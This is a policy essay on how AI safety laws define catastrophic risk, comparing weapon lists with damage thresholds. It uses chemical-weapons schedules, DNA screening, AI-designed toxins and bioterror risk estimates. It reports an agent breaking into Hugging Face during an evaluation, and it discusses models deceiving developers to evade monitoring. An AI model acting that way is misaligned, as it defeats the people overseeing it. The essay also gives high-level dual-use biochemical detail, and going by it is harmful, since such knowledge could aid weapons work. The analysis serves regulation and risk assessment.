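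Their proposal covers systems that every threshold based on computing power misses. They write that Ukraine's armed forces already use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. The proposal is also meant to protect ordinary research. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could recognise military targets isn't covered, because its capability for harm isn't immediate.

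But the proposal joins nearly everything with "or" and sets no minimum amount of harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a program that deletes one person's files has intentionally employed an AI system to cause digital harm, which the proposal's wording counts as weaponization. Gupta and Reddie want governments to build live tests that measure how well systems perform dangerous tasks, and such tests could supply a sensible minimum. Until someone sets that minimum, their definition has the same problem the Supreme Court faced in *Bond*.

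### Proposals in Congress

The United States had no federal law of this kind at the start of December 2026, though several bills and drafts were circulating. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that advocates, experts and some industry leaders were urging Congress to act, and that the accord six technology executives had signed with President Trump in September was voluntary. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In legal terms, a duty of care is a standard rather than a rule.

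Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that Congress define catastrophic risk "in line with" California's SB 53. The company would be subject to such a law and already has to work with SB 53's definition. The framework then directs developers' attention to four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Unlike California's list, this one omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes automated research, and doesn't limit the cyber category to attacks without human supervision.

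By October, Anthropic representatives were showing lawmakers a draft bill. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico and Reuters, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

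This combined test is attached to a much stronger control than any of the three states has adopted, and it is narrower than their tests in two ways. First, if the reported wording is complete, the government could not block a model for helping to make nerve agents, however many people an attack might kill. Second, the word "imminent" fits biological weapons poorly. A model might give decisive help to a group that still needs two years to finish its weapon, and a court could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent on the day of release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

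### Incident reports that arrive late

All three state laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The damage test causes a different problem here, because three of the four kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred. The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth can occur before anyone is hurt, and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

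Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March, removes the model's refusals in April and sells access to a group that carries out an attack in November. Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until the attack injures somebody. A report in March could have let the police look for the thief and warned hospitals or power companies to prepare. By November, reporting the theft mostly helps investigators, and nobody can retrieve copies of the weights.

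New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline is of limited help in the example because the 72 hours still begin after the injury. All three laws also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

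In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Under the state definitions, a break-in that causes no bodily injury is reportable only if it fits the clause on deception. An agency would still want to know about it, because it shows that a model can escape a test and break into someone else's computers.

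A federal bill that came two days after the disclosure has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. But a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

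Lawmakers had some reason to require reports only after harm. Companies face attempted intrusions all the time, and an agency with a small staff could miss the important report among thousands of trivial ones. Injuries are also easy to recognise. But a law can keep the number of reports down without requiring an injury if it names a few serious events to report. Anthropic's framework would make any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights reportable, even if nobody is hurt, although it keeps the injury requirement for loss of control. The EU's Code likewise requires a report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

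The state laws do provide some earlier information. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. These summaries describe what a company expects to happen, and an incident report can reveal that the company was wrong.

### Five capabilities under four tests

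A few invented cases show where lists, damage limits and combinations disagree. A list can name specific agents or general weapon types, so two of the four tests compared here are lists. The first contains the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the American select agents. The second covers any CBRN weapon, using the treaties' definitions of chemical and biological weapons. The third test is California's, and the fourth is a limit of $1 billion in expected damage a year. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 expected deaths a year would reach the limit.

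Suppose that five models each add one of these dangers:

- ten small releases of chlorine a year, which kill one person in total and injure a few more;
- a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack with a scheduled nerve agent that kills 200 people;
- a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that somebody deliberately releases a pathogen that is on no list and kills a million people;
- a 5 per cent yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a winter blackout, kills 200 people and costs another $38 billion;
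- a million frauds a year that take $10,000 each.

| Capability | Expected damage a year | Named agents | CBRN weapon types | California-style test | $1 billion expected-harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chlorine releases | About $10 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduled nerve agent | $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a 1 per cent risk is "material" | No |
| Unlisted pandemic pathogen | $10 billion | No | Yes | Yes, if a 0.1 per cent risk is "material" | Yes |
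| Cyberattack on the grid | $2 billion | No | No | Only if the model acts without meaningful supervision | Yes |
| Many small frauds | $10 billion | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

The four tests don't agree about any of the five.

The list of weapon types covers chlorine because the treaty definition includes unscheduled chemicals in any quantity. Both damage tests leave it out because so few people are hurt. Combining the list with a damage test therefore leaves chlorine out, as supporters of the combination want, because ordinary criminal law can handle the danger.

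The nerve agent meets every test except the expected-harm limit. A 1 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills 200 people adds only two expected deaths a year. A regulator who finds this result unacceptable could lower the limit, or give extra weight to large events as the Dutch nuclear rule does. California's test covers the attack more simply, because it sets a minimum size for the event but no numerical minimum for its probability. Without that number, a developer can argue that 1 per cent isn't material.

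Only the list of named agents misses the pathogen, because nobody has added it yet. The list of weapon types covers it as a "biological weapon" without an update. But if a well-meaning researcher lets the pathogen escape by accident, it isn't a weapon under the treaty. The list of weapon types then no longer applies, and California's CBRN route probably doesn't either, although a million people still die. The expected-harm limit treats the accident and the attack alike.

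The grid attack meets both halves of California's test if the model runs it alone. If three people supervise it, the attack falls outside the test because no listed route applies, even though the blackout and the 200 deaths are the same. The expected-harm limit covers both versions. The route in Anthropic's draft bill might too, because it reportedly refers to cyberattacks without requiring that the model act alone, although the risk would also have to be imminent.

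Fraud is the hardest case for the combination. California's second route includes theft by false pretence, so a model that defrauds people without supervision is on the list. The total loss of $10 billion is ten times the $1 billion floor, but the floor applies to a single incident, and each victim loses only $10,000. The statute doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that one automated campaign counts as one, however many victims it has. That argument fails if a thousand unconnected criminals each run their own scheme. As Karnofsky suggested, banks would probably respond before losses grew this large, so $10 billion may be too high an estimate, though a tenth of that would still equal the floor.

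### What each test leaves out, the combination leaves out too

The fraud and supervised cyberattack cases come from the same feature of the combined test. Requiring two conditions makes a definition narrower than either condition alone. Suppose that officials looking back would have wanted to control 100 capabilities, that the list missed 30 of them, and that the damage test missed 20. A law that requires both misses at least 30. It misses 50 if no capability escaped both tests. In general, if the list misses a share *a* and the damage test a share *b*, the combination misses between

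max(*a*, *b*) and *a* + *b*,

up to a maximum of everything. A law that accepts either test would miss at most 20 of the 100 capabilities, and perhaps none.

False alarms follow the opposite pattern. If the list wrongly catches 100 harmless capabilities and the damage test wrongly catches 60, a law that requires both catches at most 60 of them, while one that accepts either catches between 100 and 160. Which version is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous capability or to restrict a harmless one, and that depends on what the law makes the developer do.

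An unnecessary order to withdraw a model could cost a company billions of dollars and deprive its customers of something useful, so it is reasonable to allow such orders only when a capability meets both the list test and the damage test. An unnecessary risk assessment takes some staff time and adds pages to a report. The state laws impose mainly lighter duties of this kind, yet they apply them only when both tests are met. It would make more sense to require developers to assess any capability that meets either test, and to require both only for blocking a release.

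Critics of Anthropic's draft bill have focused on what its combined test leaves out. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not use the bill to act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. This is correct, but other laws can still address such harms. Fraud is already a crime, and a bank regulator can require better checks without deciding whether an AI model is dangerous. Maldonado similarly argues that frontier laws should be limited to exceptional risks, while separate laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data govern how people use AI systems.

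Her division works when another law covers the rest. In the supervised attack on the grid, prosecutors can use computer crime laws to punish the attackers if they find them, but those laws don't require a developer to test its model before the attackers get it. A drafter could close this gap by adding expert-level assistance with cyberattacks to the routes, as California already lists such assistance with weapons. Counting linked incidents over a year as one incident would also cover some large fraud campaigns.

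Neither change would help with a danger that nobody has thought of. A drafter would need something like SB 1047's clause on harms of comparable severity to cover one, and developers would again have to guess which disasters a regulator has in mind. That guesswork is tolerable if the clause only requires developers to investigate and report dangers they notice, but it is much harder to defend if the clause could bar a company from releasing a model because of a danger that no one had described beforehand.

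## Whether lists catch the dangers that matter

Critics make two objections to lists of weapons, and both can be true of the same list. First, drafters can list only the dangers they know about, so a newly invented poison or an engineered virus falls outside the list. Second, lists cover too much, because "CBRN weapon" includes a gas that might kill ten people as well as a virus that might kill ten million.

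*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how laws come to have both faults. Many legal rules regulate a proxy, which is an easily recognised substitute for what lawmakers care about. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely above the limit and others drive dangerously below it, but everybody can tell what it requires, so it is usually worth having. A proxy becomes a problem when it no longer matches its purpose, which is especially likely when the technology changes.

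One of the article's examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union soon planned a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. The article reads "in orbit" as requiring a full circuit, which would make the missile legal even though it could strike from space and evade American early warning radars. The Soviets did not accept a better-drafted ban until 1979. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its legislature defined driverless cars so broadly that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and start again.

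A list of named agents is also a proxy, standing in for everything someone could use to poison or infect large numbers of people.

### Forty thousand candidate molecules

The best-known evidence that lists miss new dangers comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American firm that designs drugs by computer. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the firm to tell a conference how its technology could be misused. The firm's software proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those that look toxic. Its scientists made it reward toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, many other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors, including the firm's chief executive, Ekins,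 published the result in 2022. Ekins's slide deck, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reprints the first page of their paper.

The toxicity scores were computer predictions, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a summary from a co-author's university, confirms that nobody made any of the molecules. Many might prove impossible to make or not very poisonous. The team had also steered the search towards compounds like VX, so it is not very surprising that VX turned up. Outsiders can't easily check the work, because the authors withheld details of their approach and, as Ekins recounts, the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

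Even a low success rate would be a problem for a list of named agents. If one candidate in a thousand worked as predicted (an illustrative figure), a few hours of computing would have produced 40 new agents. By comparison, governments have added four entries to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997.

The result is a much weaker objection to a threshold that refers to chemical weapons in general. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon counts even if it was previously unknown. But a developer still has to test whether its model helps people make such weapons, and the easiest tests to write are about agents that specialists already know. Those tests might not detect a model that is unusually good at inventing poisons. Broad wording therefore closes this gap only if testers also look for help with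 unfamiliar agents, which is roughly what Anthropic asks for in the threshold it reworded to cover novel weapons.

The experiment is also a problem for any law that selects models by computing power. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team used a 2015 Mac. California's statute applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover software like this however it defined danger.

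### From Salisbury to the schedules

The Novichok nerve agents show how long a known danger can stay off a list. Soviet chemists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute responsible, revealed the programme in 1992, shortly before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, but the Convention's schedules did not name the agents. In a report for the Convention's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

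On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died on 8 July after coming into contact with the agent in a discarded perfume bottle. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to the schedules, and the Convention's members agreed on 27 November 2019. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

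The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported in October that the poison resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules, even though some of the new entries covered whole families of chemicals.

Other gaps are older. Costanzi, Crowley and Dando point out in *The CWC Schedules*, a statement to the Convention's 2023 review conference, that the original schedules covered the chemicals that had mattered to twentieth-century weapons programmes. The 2019 additions left out the ingredients for making the new agents. By the statement's count, the schedules include only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system and two natural toxins. They did not list the chemicals in the incapacitating gas that killed about 130 hostages in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped it into a Moscow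 theatre to end a siege.

Governments had some reason to be slow to list Novichoks, since anyone can use a public schedule to learn which chemicals to look up. Poisoning was illegal throughout, but until June 2020 the schedules did not require countries to declare stocks of Novichoks and gave inspectors no reason to look for them. An AI company that copied its tests from the schedules in 2017 would also have left out Novichoks, and a model that could help people make them might have passed.

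### Designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that sell custom DNA to biologists use software to compare each order with a list of sequences from known threats, so that they don't supply someone with the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. The check works well as long as a dangerous order resembles something on the list.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could break that link. They used openly available design software to produce altered versions of proteins known to be dangerous. According to heise online's *Study*, they ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems. The systems could not detect them reliably, and thousands passed. After the researchers worked with the companies on an update, the systems flagged, on average, about 97 per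 cent of the variants most likely to keep their original function.

The experiment did not involve making any of the proteins. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University notes that the study did not consider whether anyone could construct them. Turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the variants may be impractical. The detection rates therefore measure how well the software recognises possible threats, and some of the missed variants may have been harmless.

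The update is encouraging for supporters of lists, because better software could recognise disguised relatives of the proteins already listed without anyone having to add 75,000 names. But the software still started from known proteins, so it would have nothing to compare with a protein that caused harm in a new way and had no dangerous relative. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire, another of the experts, thinks predicting synthetic proteins of concern will be a significant future challenge.

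### From named agents to functions

American rules on biological research have partly moved from naming agents to describing what an experiment does to them. The first federal policy on dual-use research, meaning research that people could also use to do harm, was issued in 2012. It required extra review for projects that used any of 15 named agents and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. The list contained no coronaviruses, so the policy did not cover an experiment that made a coronavirus more contagious.

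In 2017 the health department adopted a framework with no list. It covered work that researchers could expect to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. A 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It greatly expanded the list of agents for one category of research and defined the more dangerous category by outcome, so any pathogen could qualify if an experiment might turn it into a pandemic threat. Guidance on DNA orders changed in a similar way. Under the 2010 version, suppliers were to look for sequences from listed agents, and the 2023 version added sequences from any organism that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

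The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order covers research on an infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. It does not name specific agents. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving laboratories with the order's definition and temporary instructions from the agencies that fund them.

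A functional definition of this kind can cover an agent that nobody has listed, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate deaths. "Makes a virus spread more easily" describes a capability, and an AI threshold could use the same words, so that a model crosses it if it significantly helps a novice make any virus spread more easily. But this definition is harder to apply with certainty than a list, which a researcher can check in minutes. Under the order, she has to predict the result of an experiment she hasn't done and then judge whether the consequences for society would be significant. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, and researchers disputed that the work was dangerous.

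### What chemical weapons have done so far

The objection that lists cover too much is usually about chemical and radiological weapons. Chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in the damage they could do, though many people, including the Seoul ministers, mention them together.

| Event | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo underground, 1995 | Sarin, released by a religious group | 14 |
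| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Sarin, in rockets | Estimates from several hundred to about 1,400 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Mustard gas and nerve agents, dropped by aircraft | About 3,000 to 5,000 |
| American anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax, sent by post | 5 |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax, released by accident from a military plant | At least 66 |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | Pandemic virus | About 15 million, on the World Health Organization's estimate |
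| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | Pandemic virus | Perhaps 50 million |

COVID-19 killed as many people in two years as 3,000 chemical attacks on the scale of Halabja would, and the Halabja attack required a state with an air force. An attacker who wants to hurt ten times as many people with a chemical generally needs much more of it, because it has to reach each victim, whereas a contagious disease multiplies as it spreads.

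The comparison is less one-sided if it includes only deliberate attacks. The anthrax letters killed fewer people than the sarin in Tokyo, and both pandemics in the table were far deadlier than any known biological attack. The case for treating biological weapons as worse therefore rests on a forecast of what a contagious agent could do, not on the record of attacks. That forecast is still a sound reason to worry about them more.

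The Tokyo attack killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, so even this serious chemical attack would only just meet California's floor of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The group behind it had trained chemists and its own production plant. A novice working alone with a model's help would probably do less harm, so a damage floor might exclude most of what he could realistically achieve.

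Keeping chemical weapons on a list adds little burden if the control is only a duty to test, but far more if it is a ban on release. Filters fall somewhere in between, because a filter wide enough to stop every poisoner would also frustrate many students, farmers and pharmacists. Anthropic's first filters for Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. This was a sensible way to handle an overinclusive list, though anyone who read only the company's threshold would have expected the filters to cover more.

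### Repairing a list

Drafters can fix some of these faults by listing families of related chemicals instead of single substances. Costanzi and colleagues recommend this for some entries on the schedules, and also recommend narrowing some existing families. A family can cover a new variant before anyone makes it, as the updated DNA screening does for proteins. Navalny's poisoning shows the limit of this approach, since a chemist who knows where a family ends can look for agents just outside it. Drafters could widen the family, but eventually it would include pesticides and medicines.

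A catch-all clause covers what the families miss. The Convention already has one, the general purpose criterion. Costanzi and colleagues ask governments to reaffirm it and to set up a group to write guidance on its condition about types and quantities. An AI developer can't judge users' purposes before release, so its clause would need a testable standard, such as "any chemical at least as toxic as those on the list". Even then, the developer would need a reliable way to judge the toxicity of molecules that nobody has made, and the only quick way is the kind of prediction that Urbina and his co-authors used.

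Drafters can also update the list faster. The Institute for Law & AI article gives an example from export controls on computer chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling. In October 2023 the department issued a new rule that covered the modified chips, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the rule took effect in less than a week. The commerce secretary said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

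The chemical schedules can't be updated as quickly as a list kept by a company or a single agency, because a change needs the agreement of governments that may include the suspected attacker's. But even the chip rule took a year to catch up, although the department knew what to look for because Nvidia was selling the chips openly. The developers of a new nerve agent would keep it secret. Fast updating shortens the time between discovering a danger and listing it, but not the time it takes to discover the danger.

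### What a novice would look for

Another reply is that new agents may matter less for novices, the people most AI thresholds are about. A novice who wants to poison somebody has little reason to choose a molecule that exists only as a prediction over a known agent, which he knows would be dangerous if he succeeded in making it.

In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) writes that lone actors plotting chemical attacks have relied on crude toxins like ricin for more than two decades, and that police have uncovered more than a dozen ricin plots. Ricin is on both Schedule 1 and the American select agent list, so both lists cover the poison chosen in these plots. Jogalekar worries that AI could make nerve agents, which are also listed, slightly easier for such people to produce and use.

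But he also says ricin is chosen partly because export controls don't cover the plants it comes from. If attackers choose what the controls overlook, stricter control of some agents could push them towards others. A model could make this easier by giving novices alternatives they would not have thought of. The reply also doesn't apply to state programmes, which have the chemists and money to develop new agents, as the Soviet Union did with Novichoks. A list of known agents therefore suits a threshold about novices better than one about experts.

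The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) describes a small study of AI-generated chemical recipes, a master's thesis by Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology, written in cooperation with an Austrian military centre. She used six AI tools that plan chemical syntheses to generate 34 routes to two ingredients of recently listed chemicals, and tried four of them in the laboratory. Some produced the intended ingredient. Others failed because the result was not reproducible, the technical standard was too low or the AI's suggestion was wrong. She judged that several of the routes needed only basic laboratory skills. Four experiments are too few to establish a success rate, and an ingredient is not a weapon, but the results suggest that the tools had some use in 2025 but were not dependable.

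### What the OPCW's advisers said about AI

An OPCW working group on AI, whose 15 members worked through 2025, included the thesis in its evidence. At the group's September meeting, the members who studied automated laboratories agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. They also discussed how AI tools could find ways to make chemical weapons without the listed ingredients.

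The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), accepts that the schedules leave out a great deal. Thousands of chemicals closely related to known agents might be as lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". The report warns that property prediction tools could let people with little formal training in chemistry pick out toxic molecules. It also warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" if someone designs a chemical with AI and has a remote laboratory make it.

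The group recommends that the OPCW use AI to map the chemicals around known agents and to find routes that start from unlisted ingredients, but none of the report's 16 recommendations would add a chemical to the schedules or set a capability threshold for AI models. The group also recommends a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of requests to chemistry software, or work on toxic chemicals or new variants of them "without legitimate context". Like the Convention's own definition, these signs combine a broad class of chemicals with evidence of purpose. A company that runs a chemistry tool can look for them only once it has users making requests, so they can't replace a test before release.

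Inspectors could use the proposed map to prepare for agents that no one has made yet, and developers could use it to write better tests and filters. But it would also be a catalogue of new poisons. Publishing it as new schedule entries would repeat the problem with Novichoks many times over, so any list based on it would probably have to stay confidential. Companies could then no longer look up what the rule covers. Governments have been supportive so far. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, welcomed the report and a new OPCW post for an AI adviser on Germany's behalf.

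### Evidence still missing

Nobody has publicly shown that a chemical or protein agent designed by AI works as a weapon, and no responsible laboratory will try. Researchers can partly test whether such designs work by having the same software redesign harmless proteins, then making the results and counting how many still function. If nearly all did, the 3 in 100 that escape the updated DNA screening would be much more worrying than if hardly any did.

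There is also little evidence about which weapons attackers would choose. Police records cover only the plots that police discovered, which may be the clumsier ones, and state programmes are secret. Uplift trials such as Anthropic's give all participants the same goal and measure how well they do, so they cannot show whether a novice with a capable model would still choose ricin. A trial could instead let participants choose the agent and record whether those with the model chose an unlisted one. The organisers would have to keep the answers secret, and might reasonably decide not to run the trial.

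The evidence on overinclusion should be much easier to collect. AI companies can count how often their filters block questions about chemistry and biology, and have specialists judge how many in a sample came from people with ordinary reasons to ask. Publishing these figures by weapon type would show how many legitimate questions are blocked because chemical weapons are on the list.

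## Whether damage can be estimated well enough to trigger a control

A damage threshold avoids the gaps in a list only if somebody can estimate the damage before the developer releases the model. Researchers have published detailed attempts at such estimates for two dangers, deliberate epidemics and cybercrime, with enough working shown for readers to check where the numbers come from.

### The calculation

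The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare this figure with and without the AI model, and add up the differences over all the kinds of attack they consider:

added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀).

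Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year without AI, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 20 per cent, the expected harm becomes $30 million, so the model adds $20 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, and the higher success rate alone $10 million. The two effects multiply, so an analyst who estimates them separately and adds the results will underestimate the total.

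The damage estimate also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is close to zero if only the developer's staff can use the model, 1 if anyone can use it through a public API, and 2 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. The same model can therefore exceed a damage limit under one form of release but not another.

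P is usually a product, as in the earlier three-stage example, because an attacker has to get through every stage. But some stages have more than one way through. If an attacker can try two routes, with chances p and q, the chance of passing the stage is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q),

because the attacker fails only if both routes fail. Say an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of getting into a company's network by deceiving an employee and a 20 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw. The chance of getting in somehow is 44 per cent. An analyst who considered only the first route would use 30 per cent and understate the risk of the whole attack. The formula assumes that the routes are independent. If companies that train their staff well also tend to keep their software up to date, the true figure is below 44 per cent.

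To fill in the numbers, Anterola and colleagues follow a six-step method that Murray and co-authors published in 2025 as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts choose a scenario with a particular attacker, target and means of attack, and break it into stages. They estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that indicate how capable a model is, estimate how far a model with given scores would change each stage, and combine the results. Where there is little data, they run a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise. They also use language models as simulated experts. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from the plausible range for each input and calculates the total. This produces a range of totals instead of a single figure.

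Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, trace the general approach to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which broke a nuclear reactor accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability. The approach assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance, as engineers can for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly, because people use it in such varied settings and its failures can be hard to notice. A damage estimate therefore also depends on a list, since it includes only the attacks that the analysts thought of. A threshold meant to cover every cause of harm may miss the same new danger that a list of weapons would miss.

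### An epidemic started by a lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate deaths from test results. He works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He supposes that in one trial, a model raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In a second, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". He then estimates how much more likely an epidemic becomes, counting only attacks by one to five people with no organisation behind them, and only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people.

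The table below gives his central inputs for three groups of people. An arrow shows a change from the world without such a model to the world with it. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
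| Would get past screening, police and other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

(Righetti's own table labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. His definition of the input and his results fit the share who would get through.)

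The last row adds up to about 0.8 releases a century without the model and 5.7 with it. Righetti assumes that one release in five would start an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then 0.16 per cent without the model and 1.1 per cent with it, very close to the 0.15 and 1.0 per cent from his simulation. The simulation estimates 2,000 deaths a year without the model and 14,000 with it, so the model adds 12,000. At about $8.75 million a life, the added deaths amount to roughly $100 billion in damage a year, before any safeguards.

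Multiplying a 1 per cent chance by Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000, not 14,000. His 14,000 is a median, so half of his simulations produced more deaths and half fewer. Strictly, expected harm is a mean, which a few terrible outcomes can pull far above the median. His 90 per cent range with the model runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the totals follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided shape he uses for many of his inputs, the mean is about four times the median. The model would then add something like 50,000 expected deaths a year. A law that limits "expected deaths" needs to specify which of these figures a developer should report.

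The inputs also show which group most of the risk comes from. Without the model, about three quarters of the successful releases come from the small group with PhDs. With it, about 60 per cent come from science graduates, who are far more numerous and are more often able to do the work with the model's help.

Only about a third of the increase follows directly from the result of the first trial. If science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1 to 11 per cent and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic goes up to about 0.5 per cent. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that such a model would also double the success rate of people with PhDs, raise that of other people tenfold, and make people without PhDs twice as likely to try, since more of them would think they could succeed. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial wouldn't test any of them. He warns that effects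 like these will be hard to measure, and that an estimate that leaves them out could greatly understate the risk.

The second trial hardly affects the calculation. The model in this scenario gives good planning help, but the chance of getting past screening and police stays the same. Righetti assumes that the additional people who get that far would be less able, which roughly offsets the benefit of better plans.

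He gives a low rating to the evidence for three of his six inputs: laboratory success, the number of people who would try, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. He judged how long would-be attackers persist by looking at past terrorist plots and then, as a sanity check, at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The number who would try is perhaps the weakest input. If willingness is unrelated to ability, his figures imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide even without AI. An intelligence agency might know whether that is roughly right, but an AI company probably doesn't.

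### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with very good records at predicting events, reviewed a draft of Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their medians look reassuringly similar to his:

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
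| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

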